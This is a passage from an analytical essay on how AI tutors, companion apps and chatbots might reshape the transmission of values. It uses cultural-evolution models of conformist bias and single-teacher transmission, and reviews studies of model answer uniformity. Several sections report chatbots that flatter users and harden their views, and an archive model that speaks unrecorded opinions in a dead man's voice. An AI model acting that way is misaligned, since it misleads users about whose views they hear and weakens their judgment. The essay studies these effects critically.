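The greater danger is that an AI tutor makes the same errors with everyone. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a child who consults ten adults is protected because they are wrong about different things. If each adult is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority misleads her only about 2 percent of the time. If all ten learned a commandment from the same AI tutor, they will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the majority will mislead her 20 percent of the time. A tutor could therefore be more accurate than the average parent and still leave a religious community worse at correcting its errors. Showing the original verse next to the tutor's explanation would help, as would a teacher who disagreed with that explanation.

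A companion app relaying a grandparent's advice has more freedom to change it. If a boy who wants to leave school asks what his grandmother would say, the app may have notes from a conversation in which he described her views. It has to choose which views to use and adapt them to his question, which is closer to taking inspiration from her than to rephrasing her. Her fear that he will end up with nothing might reach him as encouragement to follow his own path, and he would then miss how much she values security.

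His mother would distort the message too and, judging by the comparison of human and machine retellings, might well invent more than the app would. But her inventions would differ from his uncle's, and the boy could ask them both. She could also ring the grandmother to check. The app is better than any relative at preserving a voice message, which it can store for twenty years and play back unaltered.

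An archive of a dead man's recordings can do the same on a larger scale, and it is the clearest case where AI could copy values more faithfully than people do. People forget the wording of a story within days. An archive that finds and plays the passage where he explained why he obeyed his own father makes no copying errors. It could also help descendants who don't speak his language, as long as they can compare the translation with the original.

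Someone may ask an AI archive of a grandfather's recordings about a subject he never mentioned. If the archive answers anyway, in his voice, it is continuing a text, the task in which a model's own defaults influence the output most. His granddaughter might hear that he would have wanted her to decide for herself, when the sentiment came from the model. She can't tell unless the archive marks which sentences he actually said. Even a perfect recording captures his views at only one age. A man who praised strict obedience at 50 may have changed his mind by 80, and relatives who knew him would pass on the change.

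### From sentences to values

All of these experiments score texts, which doesn't show whether readers adopt the values in them. Ghafouri and Ferrara partly addressed this by giving readers either an original text or one that had been through 100 steps and a final rewrite. People who read the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, against 42 percent for the retold version, but the two groups' support for the renovation did not differ significantly. When the text was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, readers of the retold version found it much less balanced and felt less sure of their opinion, but they supported the invitation about as much as readers of the original did.

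So a text can lose most of its details with little effect on what people favor. This is only partly reassuring, because each comparison had about 200 participants, too few to rule out a small effect, and most of them probably already supported libraries in some form. A child meeting an idea for the first time has less of an existing attitude to rely on. People who read the retold essay on data privacy were also less inclined to condemn organizations that failed to balance competing concerns, which hints at a change in something closer to values.

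For a learner to adopt a value, the message has to arrive intact and the learner has to accept it. Suppose an app relays a grandmother's advice to her grandson accurately 90 percent of the time, and he accepts 20 percent of what it relays accurately. His mother relays the advice accurately only 60 percent of the time, but he accepts half of what she gets right. He then adopts his grandmother's actual advice 18 percent of the time from the app and 30 percent from his mother. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more accurate source can be less effective, and the chain experiments measure only accuracy. China's new politics textbooks gave every student on the new course the same text, yet on most questions they persuaded only a small share of those who didn't already agree.

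Values can also survive after people forget the words used to teach them. A woman may forget every proverb her father recited and still put obedience first, because she remembers what happened when she answered back. Parents teach much of what they pass on through what they reward and refuse, which no text chain could capture. A companion app could repeat "listen to your elders" to a boy word for word every evening and still undermine the lesson by doing whatever he told it to for the rest of the day.

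## How AI could strengthen or weaken the pull of the majority

Children who follow the majority are less likely to pick up one adult's mistake, but also less likely to pick up a value that few people hold. AI could strengthen the majority's pull by making common answers seem more common than they are. It could also weaken that pull by agreeing with whatever each user already thinks.

### Copying the majority more than in proportion

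Suppose 60 percent of the adults in a town put independence first and the rest put obedience first. If each child copies one adult at random, each has a 60 percent chance of putting independence first, so the majority stays about the same size. This is called unbiased copying, because children adopt each value in proportion to how common it is. Children have a conformist bias if their chance of adopting independence is higher than 60 percent simply because most adults put it first.

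Social psychologists often call giving in to group pressure "conformity." In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group about 32 percent of the time, although they could see the right answer. In a 1990 version, the rate was 58 percent when the others belonged to the participant's own group and 8 percent when they belonged to a different one.

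In Asch's experiments, people who wrote their answers privately tended to resist the majority, so he mostly measured what people will say in front of others. Conformist bias concerns what a learner actually adopts. A girl may tell her friends that she never asks her parents' permission, but keep asking. Public conformity and conformist bias can overlap, because a majority can inform people as well as pressure them. *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tourist who tries durian, a foul-smelling fruit, because so many local people eat it.

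Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson expressed conformist bias as an equation in 1985. In the version that the modeling tutorial *Biased transmission* uses, each child observes three adults and adopts their value if they all agree. If two of the three put independence first, an unbiased child adopts it with probability 2/3, and a conformist child with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. *D* runs from 0, which is unbiased copying, to 1, which means always siding with the majority. Averaging over all the trios a child might observe gives

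*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the share of adults who put independence first and *p*′ is the share of their children who do. In the town above, *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) is 0.048. Independence therefore rises from 60 to 61.4 percent in one generation if *D* is 0.3, and to 62.9 percent if *D* is 0.6.

These steps look small, but they grow as the majority does. Repeating the calculation shows what happens to the 40 percent who put obedience first:

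| Strength of conformist bias | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| *D* = 0.3 | 38.6% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| *D* = 0.6 | 37.1% | 18% | 1% | 0% |

The push is zero when a population is evenly divided and strongest when the majority reaches about 79 percent. After that it weakens because fewer people are left to convert, but a small minority still loses roughly a fraction *D* of its share in every generation. Eventually only one value is left, which is called fixation. For populations with more than two values, where children still observe three people each, *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* shows that the value that starts out most common replaces all the others, even if it doesn't start with a majority.

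A neighboring town might start with only 40 percent of people putting independence first. If *D* is 0.3 in both towns, after ten generations 83 percent put independence first in the original town and 17 percent do in the neighboring one. People within each town have become more alike and the towns have become more different, but the average across both is still 50 percent. Migration between the towns need not reduce this difference if newcomers adopt the local majority's value. Nöbel and colleagues describe something similar among chimpanzees in Ivory Coast, where females who join a new group take up its way of cracking nuts. But all this depends on people learning from their neighbors, and a chatbot may give the same answer in both towns.

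### How conformist people are

The evidence that people have this bias comes mostly from simple laboratory tasks. In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) paid people to pick the longest of several lines, showed them what others in the room had picked and let them choose again. The 74 participants in the main analysis were more likely to copy the most common choice than its share of the group would predict, and the bias grew stronger when there were more lines to choose from. The researchers explain this with an example in which half of all people wear black shirts. If shirts come in only two colors, chance alone may account for this, but if they come in ten, something is drawing people to black. Values also come in more than two kinds, so experiments with two options may understate the bias.

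*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* examined an everyday setting and found that people followed the majority no more than in proportion to its size. Nobody seems to have measured *D* for values, and it could be close to zero. *D* would be hard to estimate from surveys of a whole population, as the title of *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* suggests. If young people became more alike, the cause could equally be conformist bias or a school curriculum that favored one value everywhere.

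AI could have the effect of a higher *D* without changing anyone's psychology, if the sources that children copy exaggerate the majority. Suppose each child learns this value from a chatbot 10 percent of the time and from a random adult otherwise, with no conformist bias at all. If the chatbot favors independence in 90 percent of its answers, the share in the first town becomes

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63,

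which is about what *D* = 0.6 would produce. In the neighboring town, however, the same chatbot raises independence from 40 to 45 percent, whereas conformist bias of that strength would lower it to 37. So a source with very uniform answers strengthens the majority only where the majority already agrees with it. Elsewhere it works against the majority, and it makes the two towns more alike.

### Fewer answers than people give

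Models give more uniform answers than people, at least to simple questions. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 96 categories. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95 percent of the time, while 31 percent of people in an earlier study named it first. Across 20 categories with comparable data, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's. The comparison is rough, because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who listed as many examples as they could rather than naming just one.

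Parikh had full data on people for 14 categories, and the models' most common answer matched people's in only five. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. The prompts also asked for things such as trees and countries rather than values. The closest to a value question asked for a virtue, and it produced some of the most varied answers, with "honesty" the most common at just 23 percent.

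For longer answers, the evidence that models give similar responses is weaker than it first appeared. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. Across 100 open-ended questions, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity score above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this threshold is too easy to reach. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of pairs exceeded it, partly because they responded to the same prompt. Pairs from the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the low threshold does not explain all of the repetition. Neither team collected people's answers to the same questions for comparison.

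In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the values that models and people cite when judging moral dilemmas. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and had models judge the same cases and give reasons. The ten values that models cited most made up 81.6 percent of all the values in their reasons, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy came first on both, but it accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

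This is the best evidence that models exaggerate values that are already common. That exaggeration would favor independence over obedience, since autonomy is close to what Schwartz calls self-direction. But people on one English-language forum may not represent the people in any particular town, and the models read reworded versions of the dilemmas. The contrast was also milder within a single dilemma, where people's reasons averaged 0.57 on a scale of variety from 0 to 1 and the models' averaged 0.46.

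The models' verdicts were closest to people's when people agreed with one another. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, GPT models differed from people by about 34 percentage points on average. If half of the commenters think an act is acceptable, a gap of that size means the model gives one verdict about 84 percent of the time. Conformist bias would have no effect on an even split, because there is no majority to exaggerate, but the models' verdicts still favored one side, usually that of the person who acted.

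Other evidence suggests that models can give similar answers that don't reflect typical human preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which of several answers to everyday requests they preferred. For example, one answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's preferences varied widely within every country and were close to balanced on average. In English, all 21 models gave similar answers, which favored reason over tradition and self-expression over security, and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved toward traditional answers in Hindi.

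When a family and its community both value obedience, a chatbot answering in English is more likely to oppose the local majority's view than to reinforce it. If the family lives in a secular city, the chatbot may instead reinforce a majority that disagrees with them.

### Feeds that rank by popularity

A ranking algorithm can exaggerate the majority even if every post comes from a person. Imagine a feed that shows posts supporting independence with probability

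*pᶠ* / (*pᶠ* + (1 − *p*)*ᶠ*).

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses this expression for conformist learners, but it can also describe a feed. If *f* is 1, the feed reflects opinion accurately. If *f* is 2 and 60 percent of people put independence first, about 69 percent of posts will support it. A teenager who copies one of those posts at random has no bias toward the majority, yet her chance of adopting its value is about 69 percent, compared with about 65 percent for someone who always sides with the majority of three neighbors. In the original model, the most common variant eventually spreads to everyone even when *f* is only 1.1.

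Popularity can also start by accident. Nöbel and colleagues describe two neighboring restaurants, one crowded and the other almost empty. Newcomers reasonably choose the crowded one, so if the first few customers picked the worse restaurant, everyone after them repeats the mistake. Economists call this an informational cascade and have reproduced it in laboratories. Good public information, such as online reviews, can end a cascade quickly. A post that says children should think for themselves may likewise become popular because of a few early likes, but readers have nothing like restaurant reviews to help them find out if they have picked the wrong value.

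Feeds also make other people's choices unusually visible. In a second experiment, Muthukrishna and colleagues replaced up to 40 percent of the information about others' choices with random answers and told participants how much they had replaced. The conformist bias was stronger when the information was more reliable. A like count may also strengthen this bias if people trust it.

Real feeds rank posts by more than popularity. Many favor whatever holds attention, which can make a loud minority look like a majority. They also respond to each user's habits, so a religious teenager may mostly see what is popular with other religious teenagers. That could make the members of each online group more alike while preserving the differences between groups, much as conformist bias does for towns. No experiment seems to have tested how popularity rankings affect value priorities, so the size of these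 effects is unknown.

### Conforming to machines

A single model would have the most influence if young people took its answer for what everyone thinks. Parikh's results suggest that a boy who asks three chatbots whether to obey an unfair rule gets something closer to one opinion repeated three times, though he may believe he has three opinions. No study seems to have tested directly whether people treat a chatbot's answer as the general view, but several have tested whether machines can pressure people the way a group does.

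*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated Asch's experiment with robots. Sixty adults matched lines either alone, with three people who gave wrong answers on 12 of the 18 trials, or with three small humanoid robots that did the same. The people made participants less accurate, but the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, either alone or with the robots. On the trials where the robots were wrong, children with the robots made more mistakes than children alone, and 74 percent of those mistakes matched the robots' answer. The robots' presence did not make children less accurate when the robots were right, so distraction is an unlikely explanation.

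The study had no group of children with human peers, so it can't show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in. Like Asch's original, the experiment tested what participants said aloud about an obvious fact. A child who named the wrong line had not necessarily come to believe it was the right one, let alone changed a value. Children's reports of their own conformity aren't reliable either. In a school study, *Who will you imitate?*, children reported imitating a robot's odd movements more than the video recordings showed.

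Teenagers may fall in between. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) describes 22 secondary school students who worked on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. Although all had produced evidence for the right solution, 14 accepted the robot's, three immediately and 11 after a debate. The study tested persuasion by one robot rather than pressure from a group, and it had no human partner for comparison.

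Chatbots can apply group pressure to opinions as well. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues, one of which was self-driving cars, with one, three or five chatbots. Only the number of chatbots varied, not the content they presented. On a six-point scale, people who faced three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points toward the chatbots' view, while those who faced only one moved 0.16 points away. Five chatbots did not move people further than three.

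Participants who talked with several chatbots felt more pressure to agree, but they did not report relying more on what the chatbots told them. One participant compared the five chatbots to "a high school clique". The pressure they felt resembles the pressure in Asch's experiment more than the conformist bias in the equation, and it may not outlast the conversation. The result needs repeating, because each condition had only about 30 people and there was a clear difference on only one of the two issues.

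A chatbot's influence can reach people who never used it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking with a chatbot that took a side. The chatbot affected their positions and how they then communicated with another person. If most students in a class prepared with the same model, the other students could hear the model's view from several classmates and reasonably mistake this for independent agreement.

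### Chatbots that agree with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees too readily. Ibrahim and colleagues define this as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning, and contrast it with a neutral AI that presents several perspectives. A sycophantic chatbot takes whichever side the user takes, so it supports obedience with one teenager and independence with another.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or reflected what most people thought of their behavior. This is an unusually direct comparison between hearing the majority's judgment and being shielded from it. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with an AI that either flattered them or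 didn't. The sycophantic AI left people less inclined to help or make amends.

Agreement can also make opinions stronger. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites work by Rathje and colleagues, who found that sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, people who had five chatbots agree with them moved 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 points for people who had three. People with one agreeing chatbot moved 0.25 points, which was not significantly different from either figure, so these results don't show that each additional chatbot strengthens opinions further.

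A girl may put obedience first while most of her friends in class find that childish and tease her when she goes home on time. Without support, she might gradually come round to their view, but a companion app could support her by telling her every evening that respecting her parents is admirable. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter in the group sharply reduced conformity, even when the dissenter's answer was also wrong. A chatbot might have a similar effect on her, though it speaks to her in private.

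The equation gives a rough idea of what this could do to a population. Suppose children first take on a value at home and then feel the pull of their peers. Let *r* be the share, equal on both sides, for whom a chatbot's support cancels that pull. The rest respond to their peers as before, so

*p*′ = *p* + (1 − *r*) *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

If *D* is 0.6 and a chatbot protects half of all young people in this way, the population behaves as though *D* were 0.3. After ten generations, 17 percent would still put obedience first, instead of 1 percent. No one has measured *r*, and ten generations is a long time for any technology to stay the same, but this protection would clearly slow the decline.

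The equation includes how many people hold each value, but not how strongly they hold it. Agreeable chatbots could therefore help minority values survive while also making both sides more extreme. They would protect a boy who thinks it is fine to humiliate weaker classmates as readily as the girl who respects her parents. Peer correction hurts some children unfairly, but it also teaches many children to be considerate.

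If AI flattery makes human company less satisfying, as it did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people may start to avoid one another. They would then have fewer chances to find out what most of their friends think, so the pull of the majority may weaken further over time.

But the protection may fail, because models can also follow a crowd. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model answers multiple-choice questions alone, then again after learning of an invented consensus. On average, models adopted the consensus more often as the number of other participants rose to five, with little change between five and ten. If the girl tells her companion that her whole class disagrees with her, it might lean toward the class's view.

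### A shared tutor and a personal companion

Whether a chatbot strengthens or weakens the pull of the majority probably depends on how much information it has about the user's opinions, because it can't flatter a view it hasn't been shown.

If a whole school system shares one tutor, its uniform answers should have more effect than its flattery. Students mostly ask it to explain things, such as why people obeyed an unjust king, and these questions reveal little about their own values. The tutor also has the same instructions for everyone. Its answers would then pull students toward the values reflected in them, and the students' own discussions could spread those values further. If those values match the local majority's, the effect would be much like a higher *D*. If they don't, the tutor would weaken the local majority and make different communities more alike, which ordinary conformist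 bias does not do.

This pull is fairly easy to reduce. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write four answers representing diverse values in a single reply, the share of cases with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with at least one emphasizing security rose from 30 to 53 percent. But the wording of the request matters. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were durian, so an AI tutor told only to avoid obvious answers might replace one standard answer with another.

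If a companion chatbot remembers a teenager's opinions and depends on her coming back, its tendency to agree with her should usually be the stronger influence. It would help her keep values that her classmates reject, and it would do the same for classmates with the opposite values. I expect its users to conform less but disagree with each other more firmly. This prediction is less certain than the one about tutors, because companies can make their chatbots less flattering and the experiments on sycophancy did not track anyone's value priorities.

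The prediction for companions could reverse for younger children. A 16-year-old usually has opinions for a chatbot to agree with, but a 7-year-old who asks whether he must always do as he is told may not have one yet and may adopt the model's usual answer. Children his age were also the ones who followed the robots. A personal companion may therefore influence him in much the same way as a shared tutor.

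## One AI teaching many people: whether values change faster

If one AI system taught every child, a new value could take over a population in far fewer generations than if children learned from many different people. But new values would not necessarily replace old ones more often. Whether AI speeds up value drift therefore depends on whether "faster" refers to how quickly each new value spreads or how often values are replaced.

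### Three meanings of "rate"

A country could put obedience first for a thousand years, switch to independence over the next fifty, and then keep independence first for another thousand. It would replace its top value only once in about two thousand years, but the replacement would be quick. The share of people who put independence first would rise by two percentage points a year during the switch and stay constant before and after it.

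The long-run rate is how often a new variant completely replaces an old one. The replacement time is how long one such replacement takes, from the first person to adopt the new variant to the last. The yearly change is how far the population's average moves in a year, even if no variant completely replaces another. Archaeologists who study stone tools mostly care about the long-run rate. A grandmother who finds her grandchildren's priorities strange has noticed about fifty years of accumulated yearly change.

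### How often one value replaces another

Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011), in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, defined the long-run rate as

*R* = *N* *u* *π*.

Here *N* is the number of people, *u* is how many new variants each person introduces per generation, and *π* is the chance that a variant held by one person eventually spreads to everyone. If each of 25 people introduces a new variant once every ten generations, the group gets 2.5 new variants per generation. If each variant has a 4 percent chance of spreading to everyone, *R* is 0.1, or one replacement every ten generations.

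The 4 percent comes from random copying. In the baseline model, each newborn copies a randomly chosen person, and then someone else dies at random. Suppose all 25 people start with different variants and nobody prefers any of them. One variant will eventually replace the other 24, and each has the same chance of being the one, so *π* is 1/25. For a population of any size *π* is 1/*N*, which gives

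*R* = *N* × *u* × 1/*N* = *u*.

A bigger population produces more new variants, but each has a smaller chance, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose every newborn copies the same person, the teacher, for as long as the teacher lives. When the teacher dies, a randomly chosen survivor takes over. Researchers call this one-to-many transmission. It may have happened at Etiolles, a late Ice Age site in France, with one skilled flint worker teaching everyone else.

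A new variant that starts with the teacher takes over with probability (*N* + 1)/2*N*, which is 52 percent in a group of 25. One that starts with anybody else has a chance of 1/2*N*, or 2 percent, half of what it would have under random copying. Adding up the chances of the teacher and the 24 others gives

0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1.

The chances must add up to 1, because if everyone held a different variant, exactly one would eventually replace all the others. Having a teacher changes how the chances are distributed but not their total. So if the teacher introduces new variants no more often than other people do, *R* is still *u*. This result contradicts earlier researchers' description of cultural change under a single teacher as "very rapid", at least for the long-run rate.

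The result changes if the teacher is unusually inventive. Let the teacher introduce new variants at rate *uₜ* and everyone else at rate *uₒ*. Then

*R* = [*uₜ*(*N* + 1) + *uₒ*(*N* − 1)] / 2*N*.

In a large population, the long-run rate of change is about halfway between the teacher's rate of innovation and everyone else's, so the teacher's inventiveness counts for as much as everyone else's combined. A teacher who innovates twice as often as other people raises the long-run rate by about half, and one who never innovates cuts it by about half.

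### Quick takeovers and rare ones

A single teacher leaves the long-run rate unchanged, but each replacement is much quicker. Aoki and colleagues calculated how several ways of learning compare when nobody has a reason to prefer either variant, except in the last row, which includes a bias toward new variants. The long-run rates below assume that everyone introduces one new variant per generation.

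| How newborns learn | Chance of takeover, 25 people | Generations a takeover lasts, 25 people | Generations a takeover lasts, 125 people | Long-run rate, 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random person | 4% | 24 | 124 | 1 |
| Copy one teacher | 52% if the teacher starts it, 2% if someone else does | 4.1 or 5.1 | 5.9 or 6.8 | 1 |
| Nearly always follow the majority of four people | 0.00001% | 9.4 | 16.8 | 0.000003 |
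| Adopt the new variant if any of four people holds it | 79% | 4.5 | 6.7 | 20 |

With random copying, a variant's share of the population drifts up and down, and this lasts longer in larger populations. With one teacher, every newborn learns a variant once the teacher holds it, so it takes over completely when the last people who learned something else have died. The time this takes hardly depends on population size. If the pattern continues, a takeover in a population of a million would last about 15 generations with one teacher and about a million generations with random copying.

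Strong conformity almost stops replacement, but the few replacements that do occur are quick. In a group of 25, a new variant would take over only about once in 296,000 generations. When one does, it takes about nine generations, less than half the time needed under random copying. The rule in this model is more extreme than the conformity formula for trios of adults, because a learner hardly ever sides with the minority.

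Aoki and colleagues warn that their assumptions are extreme and that the numbers are useful only for comparing ways of learning. Random drift is usually negligible in a large population. But in their comparison, drift with one teacher removes variety about as fast as it would among 2.26 people copying one another at random, however many people there really are.

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derived a simpler version of this result. If each generation learns only from *k* randomly chosen role models, chance has the same effect as in a population of *k* people. If the population starts evenly split between obedience and independence, the split typically moves by 50/√*k* percentage points in a generation. That is about 22 points with five role models and 50 points with one, whose value everyone then adopts. So a single teacher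 can greatly increase the yearly change, even though the long-run rate stays the same.

### A teacher weakens selection

These results mostly assume that no variant has an advantage over another, which is seldom true of values. Seki and Ihara (2012) dropped that assumption in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*. In their model, a variant is better if its holders live longer or are less likely to give it up, whether or not it is wiser or morally superior. A rule that teenagers may never question an adult would count as worse if most parents who tried it soon abandoned it, even if it were good for the teenagers.

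Seki and Ihara calculated the average chance that an innovation takes over in a group of 25. For comparison, a variant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 0.04 chance of doing so.

| Innovations tend to be | Copying a random person | Copying one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Better than what exists | 0.225 | 0.057 |
| Worse than what exists | 0.0238 | 0.0287 |

With a single teacher, better innovations take over about a quarter as often and worse ones about a fifth more often. Both chances are closer to 0.04, so whether an innovation takes over depends more on luck and less on its merits.

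When newborns copy people at random, a value that people tend to keep becomes more common, so more newborns copy it. When one teacher teaches everyone, newborns learn the teacher's values, however many former pupils have given them up. People's experience of living with a value then affects the next generation mainly by changing the odds that the next teacher will hold it.

In an example from Seki and Ihara, people tend to stop making a finely decorated tool because the decoration takes so much effort. A teacher can usefully keep such a craft alive, and might do the same for a demanding value such as forgiveness. But a teacher can also keep alive a value that makes most people who try it miserable.

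*Vertical and oblique cultural transmission fluctuating in time and in space* (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019) supports the same conclusion with a model in which each child learns either from a parent or from a randomly chosen adult. Suppose half of a population puts obedience first, and these people have 10 percent more children than the rest. The share who put obedience first then rises by 2.4 percentage points in a generation if all children learn from their parents, but by only 1.2 points if half of them learn from other adults. If AI tutors took over some of what parents now teach, communities with large families would have less influence on the values of the next generation.

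### If a fifth of learning came from AI

Real children would learn from an AI and from people. As a simple illustration with invented numbers, let *m* be the share of children's values that comes from an AI, and let *q* be how often its answers favor independence. The rest comes from adults, a share *p* of whom put independence first. In the next generation the share is

*p*′ = (1 − *m*)*p* + *m* *q*.

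If *m* is 0.2, *q* is 0.9 and the population starts at 60 percent, then

*p*′ = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

The share rises to 66 percent after one generation, about 71 percent after two and 75 percent after three. Each generation closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so half the gap closes in about three generations. If *m* were only 0.05, closing half the gap would take more than thirteen generations.

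Ram and colleagues use an equation of the same form for migration between two populations. The AI is like a population that sends migrants to the other every generation and receives none. The share levels off at 90 percent, so obedience never disappears. The starting share doesn't affect the final share, so a town that began at 40 percent would also end at 90.

A rise of six percentage points in a generation would at first raise the average among all adults by only 0.1 points a year, because only about one-sixtieth of adults are newcomers in any year. Even that may be too high, because *m* is a share of what children end up valuing, not of the time they spend talking. An AI that accounted for a fifth of a child's conversations might account for much less than a fifth of her values. When experiments followed up on shifts in adults, most had shrunk or disappeared.

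The illustration also assumes that the adults have drifted toward the AI's values by the time they teach the next generation. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) shows why this matters, using a model of writing style in which many writers keep consulting the same unchanging AI. If nothing else influences them, their styles converge on the AI's exponentially fast. If each writer also keeps returning to a fixed personal style, they settle at a blend of that style and the AI's, and stay different from one another.

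The same could happen with values. If the 80 percent not from the AI came from a fixed source, such as a scripture that every generation reads afresh, the share of people putting independence first would rise from 60 to 66 percent and stay there. The first generation would look the same whether or not that source was fixed, so no one could tell from early evidence which case applied.

An AI that adapts to its user also influences people less than *m* suggests. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking six AI systems about topics such as abortion. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is most supportive of legal abortion, GPT's average answer ranged from 8.4 for liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. If an AI's answers fell halfway between each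 family's own priorities and its usual 90 percent, the effect would be the same as halving *m*, and the first generation would reach 63 percent instead of 66.

Some AI influence could work faster than one step per generation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models a social network in which an AI edits the posts people read. Everyone gives some weight to their original opinion and the rest to their neighbors' edited posts. Suppose average support for independence is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, people give their original opinion a weight of 20 percent, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way toward 0.9. After one round the average is 0.62, but after many rounds it settles near 0.69, because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already shifted. The rounds could be days apart, but the model is about opinions, and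 adults probably hold their values more firmly.

### How an AI differs from the modeled teacher

In these models, the teacher eventually dies and is replaced by someone from the population. An ordinary person's new variant still had a 2 percent chance of taking over a group of 25 because that person, or someone who had learned the variant, could become the next teacher. But an AI's pupils never become its next version. Leaving aside what AIs learn from their users, an AI's values change only when its developer changes them, on purpose or by accident.

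If everyone learned only from such a model, the long-run rate of replacement would no longer depend on *N*. It would equal the number of lasting changes to the model per generation, because every lasting change would eventually take over and nobody else's new variant could. Replacement would stop if the developer never altered the model's values. Three alterations in a generation could cause three replacements, if each version lasted long enough.

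Physicists have used the voter model, in which people repeatedly copy a random neighbor's opinion, to study the influence of "zealots", who never change theirs. *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (2017) notes that a single zealot makes the population reach consensus much faster, and always on the zealot's opinion. An AI model that keeps the same values for decades would be more like a zealot than like the flint worker at Etiolles.

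AI models can also change much more abruptly than human teachers, because a developer can switch every conversation to a new model in a day. If 3 percent of a country's schoolteachers retire each year and their replacements all have a new outlook, it takes about 17 years for half the profession to hold it. China took six years to introduce its new politics textbooks.

After an update to the AI, a population's values change gradually, because people who have already formed their values mostly keep them, while everyone who learns from the AI afterward gets the new version. Suppose the share of people who put independence first has reached 66 percent when an update cuts the share of the AI's answers supporting it from 90 to 40 percent. If the new version stays in use, the share in the next generation will be about 61 percent, instead of 71 percent without the update, a difference no single human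 teacher could make across a whole country.

Updates have already changed what chatbots say about contested subjects. Timoneda put the same abortion questions to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. When the older version took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2 on the ten-point scale. The newer version's averages for the same group were all below 5, though it still shifted its answers toward conservative users' views. When Timoneda counted refusals as neutral, the overall average changed little, from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change.

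The comparison covers attitudes to only one issue, and both versions refused to take sides in many conversations. Timoneda could not tell whether the developer, xAI, intended the change. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so he could make the comparison only because he had saved the earlier conversations.

Frequent updates could reduce random drift in values. A child who uses AI from age 8 to 18 might learn from twenty versions of it. If each version were biased in a random direction, most of the biases would cancel, leaving an average bias about a fifth the size of a typical version's. But biases that a company or government chose deliberately would not cancel if they kept pointing the same way. In the models with one teacher, innovations have no intended direction, so those models leave out deliberate bias, which may be the most important difference between an AI and a human teacher.

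### What several providers would change

How close the world is to having a single AI teacher depends on the measure. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users but no longer had most of the market. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) put ChatGPT's share of web and app sessions across six chatbots at over 81 percent in September.

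Suppose five rivals split the rest of the market equally. If ChatGPT had 81 percent, two randomly chosen sessions would use the same chatbot 66 percent of the time, as if there were only 1.5 equally popular chatbots. If ChatGPT had 50 percent, they would use the same one 30 percent of the time, equivalent to 3.3 chatbots.

More providers would make sudden changes smaller. In the update example, if the AI that changed had a fifth of the users and its rivals stayed the same, the next generation would shift by two percentage points instead of ten.

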